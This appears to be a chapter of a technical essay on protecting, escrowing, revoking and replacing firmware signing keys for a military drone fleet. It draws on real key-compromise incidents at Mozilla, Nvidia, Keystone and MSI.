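The United States can transfer nuclear authority without the outgoing president's cooperation. Donald Trump left Washington on the morning of 20 January 2021, before his successor's inauguration, with a military aide carrying the equipment for ordering a nuclear strike. According to press reports at the time, Trump's identification codes stopped working at noon and Joe Biden's, on a separate card, became valid, so nobody had to get anything back from Trump. The transfer still relied on military staff, as a fleet's key transfer would rely on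 its custodians.

**Imminent capture.** Officers who expect an enemy to reach their signing site should erase the HSM rather than carry it away, because they can replace the keys and may be caught on the way out. In January 1968 the crew of the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, ran out of time to destroy its secret papers and code machines before North Korean forces boarded. An HSM can erase its keys in seconds, so officers can wait longer than the crew could before deciding, but they need authority to act without asking anyone.

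Officers will hesitate to erase their keys if doing so would leave the fleet without updates. If signing requires *m* of *n* keys, no site should hold more than *n* − *m*, so that officers elsewhere can still sign after one site erases its keys. Each site should also hold fewer than *m*, so that captors who seize its HSMs intact and force its officers to cooperate cannot sign by themselves. With a three-of-five quorum, the limit is two keys at any site. With a two-of-three quorum, each key should be kept at a different site.

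### What escrow can and cannot do

Escrow means depositing something with a third party, the escrow agent, which releases it if agreed events occur. Depositing the vendor's signing key creates another copy of it, and the buyer still can't tell who else has one. If the drones can accept a new anchor, the root list signed in advance gives the buyer the same control with much less risk.

The buyer still needs updates to sign, so the deposit should contain everything needed to build and test the firmware and retrain the recognition model, including the exact build tools and the licences for other companies' components. An engineer from outside the vendor should periodically rebuild the firmware from the deposit and compare its hash with that of the version on the drones. Otherwise nobody will discover a missing file until the vendor has gone.

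Deposits also go out of date. If the vendor releases an update every week and makes a deposit every quarter, the deposit could be 12 releases behind. The simplest remedy is to make each deposit a condition of signing. The service's officers would refuse to sign any routine update until the escrow agent confirmed that it had the matching source code, but they could sign an emergency fix with the deposit due a few days later.

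Escrow release conditions should be events that an outsider can verify, such as a bankruptcy filing, a public announcement that support has ended, or 14 days without a fix for a flaw that is being exploited. A condition such as "failure to provide adequate support" invites dispute, and the escrow agent will normally release nothing until the dispute is settled. The contract can name an arbitrator who must decide within three days. Conditions that are too easy to meet put the vendor at risk, because its competitors would value the source code. Under American bankruptcy law, a customer that licenses software can keep its rights under the licence and a related escrow agreement even if the bankrupt company abandons the contract, but it cannot make the company keep writing updates.

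The escrow agent becomes a target, because one that served 30 vendors would hold the means to study, and perhaps control, 30 fleets. Its own government might also order it to open a deposit. The vendor can encrypt the source code before depositing it and split the decryption key between the armed service and the civilian authority. Anyone who stole the files from the agent would then be unable to read them, and neither body alone could open the deposit early, even with the agent's help.

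Depositing the signing key itself is reasonable only when the drones' chips have the vendor's public key burned in and can never accept another. Losing the signing key would then end firmware updates for the fleet, so a spare copy may be worth the risk. The vendor should split the copy into shares and deposit them with several agents in different countries, so that no single agent or government can reassemble it.

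## Replacing a compromised key across a fleet

A planned transfer can take a year, but a theft leaves much less time. The thief and the rightful holder can both make valid signatures, and a drone cannot tell which of them signed an update. Suppose the vendor in the example discovers that an intruder has copied its release key, which signs ordinary updates. The intruder could not reach the root keys, which appoint the release key, because they were offline. The vendor, the armed service and the civilian authority have to make every drone reject the stolen key before the thief uses it, without leaving the drones unable to start or to accept genuine updates.

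### The order of the response

1. The vendor establishes which keys the intruder could have copied, and the earliest date on which that was possible.
2. All three bodies stop signing anything except the files needed for the recovery.
3. Staff copy the logs from the build system, the signing room and the HSMs to storage the intruder cannot reach, before anyone reinstalls a machine.
4. The service decides which drones may keep flying.
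5. The holders of the root keys revoke the stolen key, which means telling the drones to stop accepting it.
6. In the same signed list, they appoint a new release key, generated on equipment the intruder never touched.
7. The holder of the new key re-signs the software that is known to be good.
8. Inspectors check the keys and software on every drone.

The drone vendor should start by assuming that the intruder copied every key within reach, until the logs show otherwise. This step is easy to get wrong. Keystone, which makes devices that store the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency, detected an intruder on its website on 20 October 2026. Four days later it announced that someone had taken customers' shipping details, according to The Block's *Keystone customers say breach exposed data* (2026). The company said that customers' private keys were safe. It disclosed only in a later update,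 quoted in Protos' *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak*, that the attacker had "the WebAuth key we use to verify whether a device is genuine".

The drone vendor should date the compromise from the first day an intruder could have reached the key. According to the Turkish news report *Kripto cüzdan üreticisi binlerce cihazı imha edecek*, Keystone told customers that the authenticity check was still reliable for devices made and delivered before 20 October. Keystone noticed its intruder on 20 October, so the assurance holds only if nobody had taken the key earlier. The vendor cannot rely on the dates inside signed files to tell which were signed before the compromise, because a thief can write any date. The transparency log is better evidence, since nobody can secretly add a backdated entry. The HSM's count of signatures omits any that the thief made elsewhere with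 a copy of the key.

The changes in steps 5 to 7 have to reach each drone together. The drones check their firmware's signature every time they start, so a drone that rejected the old key while its firmware still had only the old signature would not start again. The officers should therefore prepare the new root list and the re-signed firmware first. Each drone would store both, check them, and only then stop accepting the old key. If the signatures are in a separate manifest, the firmware image doesn't change, and a base with a poor radio link has to receive only a few kilobytes.

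The officers should re-sign a version only if it was in the log before the earliest date the key could have been stolen, or if an independent rebuild gives the same hash. Otherwise they might sign the thief's software with the new key.

Step 8 requires more evidence than a report that the key change succeeded. When Mozilla replaced a key in August 2026, the command for importing the new one on some Linux systems could report success while leaving the old key in place, according to The Hacker News (2026). Reports from the drones can also be forged if the keys that sign them are compromised. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2025-01* (2025) describes a security token in which every unit used the same unchanging key to prove it was genuine. Someone could recover that key from a single unpatched unit, making the proof worthless for all units, including patched ones. Each drone should therefore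 sign its reports with its own key, so that an enemy who captures one drone cannot impersonate the others.

### Revoking signed files

Machines can keep accepting a forgotten but harmful file for years, even if nobody has stolen a key. In July 2026 ESET described 11 old boot programs, called shims, that Microsoft had signed so that PCs with secure boot could run Linux and various tools. The shims had known flaws or could start other programs that did. An attacker who had gained control of a PC could install one of them and run unauthorised code at the next start, even if the PC had never used the software the shim came from. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) quotes a press account that puts the exposure at 13 of secure boot's 14 years.

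Microsoft's signing certificate for the shims expired on 27 June 2026, but that did not block them, because secure boot does not check expiry dates. A PC rejects a signed shim only if the PC's list of forbidden software includes the file or the certificate. ESET reported the shims on 16 February, and Microsoft added them to the list 113 days later, on 9 June. In a security notice published that day, Sarvepalli told administrators to update the list and then verify it on the affected machines.

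The list can also fill up. PCs typically have 32 kilobytes for it, and the response to one earlier flaw used about 10 kilobytes to forbid 150 files and three certificates. Linux developers therefore added a minimum version number, much like the drones' security counter, so that one number can exclude every older version. But older shims do not check this number, and ESET points out that an attacker could use one to start programs the number was meant to exclude. On a drone, the code that starts first should check the counter, because an attacker could otherwise install an old bootloader that ignores it.

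The drone fleet's officers should keep a list of everything they have ever signed, including test versions and repair tools, because they can't forbid a file they don't know about. At one release a week, ten years of hashes would take up less than 17 kilobytes. Public records of approved shims began in 2017, and according to ESET nobody can reliably say how many older ones PCs still accept.

Revoking a key makes devices reject every file signed with it, including legitimate files, unless someone signs those again with a new key. This is safer than blocking individual files after a theft, because nobody has a list of the files the thief signed.

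### How replaceable the key was

Mozilla's key was the easiest to replace. It signed Firefox and Thunderbird downloads for Linux, and somebody accidentally put an unencrypted copy in one of the company's private online repositories. According to CyberInsider, the only people who could open the repository were a small group of staff who could already use the key. Mozilla still revoked the key, although Kovacs, in *Mozilla Issues New Firefox GPG Key Following Exposure*, quotes the company as finding "no evidence" of unauthorised access in the available records.

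It could do so easily because the exposed key was a subkey, and the primary key that certified it had not been exposed. Mozilla used the primary key to sign the revocation on 6 August and disclosed the incident on 10 August. Mozilla's *How to rotate the Firefox Release signing GPG Key*, the internal guide for planned changes, advises starting at least a month before a key expires, so the company evidently worked much faster than usual. Most users did not have to do anything, but some Linux users had to remove the old key by hand before they could update.

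Mozilla also had to give a machine-readable reason for the revocation, and it marked the key as compromised. Earlier genuine downloads therefore stop verifying on any computer that imports the revocation, which inconvenienced people who keep old versions. Marking the key as retired would have kept old signatures valid, but a thief could then have backdated a forgery.

Nvidia had less control over the outcome. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole and published two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both had expired, one in 2014. Malware signed with the older one appeared within days. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) reports that Windows would still load it because of an exception for drivers whose certificates dated from before 29 July 2015. The exception kept old hardware working. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing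 Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* warned that revoking the certificate might also block some of Nvidia's genuine older drivers.

Nvidia could not change what Windows accepted, so users had to wait for Microsoft. At first, Microsoft advised administrators to write their own blocking rules, according to Petri. Sophos reports that Microsoft later revoked malicious drivers, some signed with certificates stolen from various publishers. If the drone fleet's designers made a similar exception for old camera firmware, a thief would look for a key that qualified for it.

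Keystone could replace its stolen key only in wallets it had not yet built, because it writes the key into each wallet during manufacture and nobody can erase or change it afterwards. Keystone's *Web Authentication* explains that a customer setting up a new wallet visits a page on the company's website, which uses a digital signature to check that the wallet is genuine. Anyone with the stolen key could build counterfeits that passed this check. Keystone therefore said it would destroy the 18,835 wallets it had in stock and use a new key in later ones.

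The stolen key was used to prove that wallets were genuine, not to sign updates. Keystone's *Firmware Checksum Verification* describes firmware as signed with the company's "official private key", which Keystone has not reported losing. Keystone said the stolen key was not used to create customers' recovery phrases or sign their transactions. Customers could therefore keep using wallets delivered before the theft, but the unsold stock became worthless because a new customer would have no way to tell those wallets from counterfeits.

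In 2023, a group called Money Message broke into the computer maker MSI's systems and demanded $4 million. The group, which said MSI did not pay, began publishing the stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. The security firm Binarly found two kinds of private key in the data. One kind signed firmware images for 57 products. The other kind, for 116 products, was used by Intel Boot Guard, which checks the firmware before a PC starts.

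Boot Guard compares a public key in the firmware with a hash that the manufacturer has burned into the chipset's fuses. Binarly (2023) concluded that a thief with the matching private keys could sign altered firmware that would pass this check. MSI could not burn a different hash into machines it had already sold. "Keys are very hard to revoke or change," Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, told Duo. Experts quoted in Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* expected the exposure to last for years. After the breach, MSI told users to download firmware only from its own website. Users had to rely on where a file came from because a valid signature no longer proved that it was genuine.

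| Case | Where a replacement was possible | Effect on existing users |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Everywhere, using a primary key that was still safe | Old downloads stop verifying, and some people had to change keys by hand |
| Nvidia | In new drivers, but only Microsoft could make Windows reject the old certificate | Exposure until Microsoft or an administrator blocked it |
| Keystone | Only in newly built wallets | Wallets already in use kept working, but the stock was lost |
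| MSI | Not in the fuses of machines already sold | Exposure for as long as the machines are in use |

### When the highest key is gone

The response procedure depends on a higher key that the thief does not have. If the thief has a quorum of the root keys, there is no such key, and each drone will accept whichever next root list reaches it first, the thief's or the genuine one. If the key holders notice the theft before the thief acts, they might reach most of the 1,700 drones in contact within a day. Technicians would have to secure the other 300 by cable and recover any drone the thief had reached first. At the earlier rate of $25 a drone, securing the 300 would cost $7,500.

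Connecting to each drone by cable helps only if technicians can write a new trust anchor. If the only anchor is burned into fuses, as in MSI's machines, the service has to replace every flight computer, scrap the drones, or keep flying them with radio updates switched off and ports sealed. A spare root key in a second fuse slot would avoid this, unless the thief had stolen that key too.

Losing a key by accident can have a similar result. *Dasharo TrustRoot Ephemeral Key Incident* (2025) describes how the firmware company 3mdeb published the wrong file for some NovaCustom laptops in late 2025. Owners who used the file to lock their laptops to NovaCustom's key could instead burn the hash of a temporary test key into the laptop's fuses, and 3mdeb had since deleted that key's private half. The affected laptops still worked, but no one, including attackers, could sign firmware for them. The only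 complete remedy was a new mainboard, so 3mdeb took responsibility and offered replacements. Its engineer had confused two files with similar names, which is a reason to test every file on a spare machine before anyone burns a fuse.

### The drones that come back late

In the example, the root keys are safe, so the 1,700 drones in contact receive the new list and the re-signed firmware at once. The service sends couriers and recalls what it can, and each week 30% of the drones still out of contact return. After *t* weeks, 300 × 0.7ᵗ drones still accept the stolen key, which is 210 after one week, 147 after two, 103 after three and 72 after four. The expected number falls below one in the sixteenth week.

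Even this estimate may be optimistic, because the drones that return first are the easiest to reach. If 50 of the 300 were in containers that nobody planned to open, and the rest returned at the same rate, 110 drones would still accept the stolen key after four weeks. The service should therefore work from a list of serial numbers and count a drone as exposed until somebody has read its anchor.

If the vendor's signature is enough, a thief with the vendor's key can install anything on those 72 drones, provided the thief can reach them. An enemy could do that by imitating the armed service's radio link or tampering with a courier's USB stick. If the drones also require the service's signature, all 72 still need new keys, but the thief can't change any of them without also stealing the service's key or tricking the service into signing.

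The earlier figures give an idea of how much this helps. Each body had a 0.725% chance of compromise, so the chance that a thief with everything needed to sign for the vendor could get an update accepted would be:

| Signatures the drones require | Before the theft | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's alone | 0.725% | 100% |
| Any two of the three bodies | 0.016% | 1.4% |
| All three bodies | 0.00004% | 0.005% |

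The any-two design is about 90 times weaker after the theft than before it, so the custodians still need to replace the stolen key quickly. The figures also hold only if the other two bodies examine what they sign. An intruder inside the vendor could send them a malicious "emergency fix" for the theft with a genuine vendor signature, and a service that signs without checking would approve it. Until the re-keying is complete, the other bodies should not treat the vendor's signature as evidence that an update is legitimate.

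### Grounding the fleet or flying it

Grounding a drone but leaving its radio on makes it easier to attack with a forged update, because the drones install updates only when they are on the ground with their motors off. To protect a drone from the stolen key, technicians have to switch off its radio or its update function until they have re-keyed it. Grounding does protect people if the drone already has malicious software that would act in the air.

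The decision therefore depends largely on whether the thief has used the key. To find out, inspectors could read the storage of 300 drones chosen at random from the 1,700 in contact, which would take about two hours at each of 40 bases. If the thief had altered 12 of the 1,700, this check would have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

| What the investigators know | Reasonable default |
|---|---|
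| Key copied, second signature required, no unknown software | Keep flying, and accept only the recovery files |
| Key copied, one signature enough, no unknown software in the sample | Fly urgent missions with updates switched off, and re-key the other drones first |
| Unknown software on any drone | Ground each drone until inspectors have checked it |
| A quorum of root keys stolen | Switch off radio updates, and fly only drones whose software and anchors inspectors have read |

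A commander may have good reason to depart from these defaults. Grounding the fleet for a day is worthwhile when *p* × *H* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that it prevents a hijacking that day, *H* is the harm a hijacking would do, and *C* is the harm from a day without drones. If a hijacking would be as bad as 100 ordinary days on the ground, grounding is worthwhile when *p* is above 1%. If an enemy were attacking and a day without drones did 20 times as much harm, the threshold would be 20%. Nobody will know *p* precisely, but this is why a commander might ground a survey fleet after a key theft and keep a fleet under attack flying after the same theft.

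The armed service should normally make this decision, because it knows what each mission is worth. The civilian authority should be able to ground flights over populated areas, because it is responsible for people who did not choose the risk. The vendor should have to report a suspected key theft within an hour but should not decide, because it might play down a theft to avoid liability or exaggerate one during a payment dispute.

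A duty officer from the service could ground the whole fleet for up to 12 hours. The service and the civilian authority would both have to agree to any extension. Without that limit, one officer helping a coup could keep a loyal force's drones on the ground while the plotters acted.

### False reports of compromise

If an emailed report of a stolen key were enough to ground 2,000 drones, an enemy could send a false one on the morning of an attack, perhaps attaching genuine but harmless files from the vendor's network to make it convincing.

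The quickest test is for an officer to send the informant a random number and ask for it back signed with the supposedly stolen key. Wayne gave similar proof when reporting eMudhra's weak keys. But an honest informant may have seen the key for sale without buying it, so a report without proof may still be true.

The custodians should respond to an unproven report with steps they can easily reverse. They can stop signing, copy the logs, switch off updates and begin inspecting drones while the fleet keeps flying. If they grounded the fleet for two days after every report, an enemy could keep it out of the air for 20 days a year by sending ten false reports, with almost no effort.

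Proof that a signing key was stolen is not enough to decide whether to ground the fleet. A thief could keep the key secret for months and then reveal it just before an attack, hoping to cause a panic. The theft would be real, but the drones might still be running only genuine software.

After a real theft, people may also send false instructions. Keystone warned customers that it would not ask them to return their wallets and that anyone who did was a fraudster, according to BTC-ECHO's *Nächster Hardware-Wallet-Hersteller gehackt*. Someone might send technicians a file of "emergency replacement keys" that contained the enemy's trust anchor. Technicians should check the new key's fingerprint by phone with an officer they know.

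A revocation message could also disable the fleet if the drones stopped working when they received it. The message should therefore need a quorum of the root keys, and a drone should never drop its last working key or the firmware it needs to start. If the custodians can re-key 1,700 drones in a day without grounding them, they can treat a doubtful report of a compromised key as true, as Mozilla did with its exposed key. An enemy would then gain little by inventing such a report.
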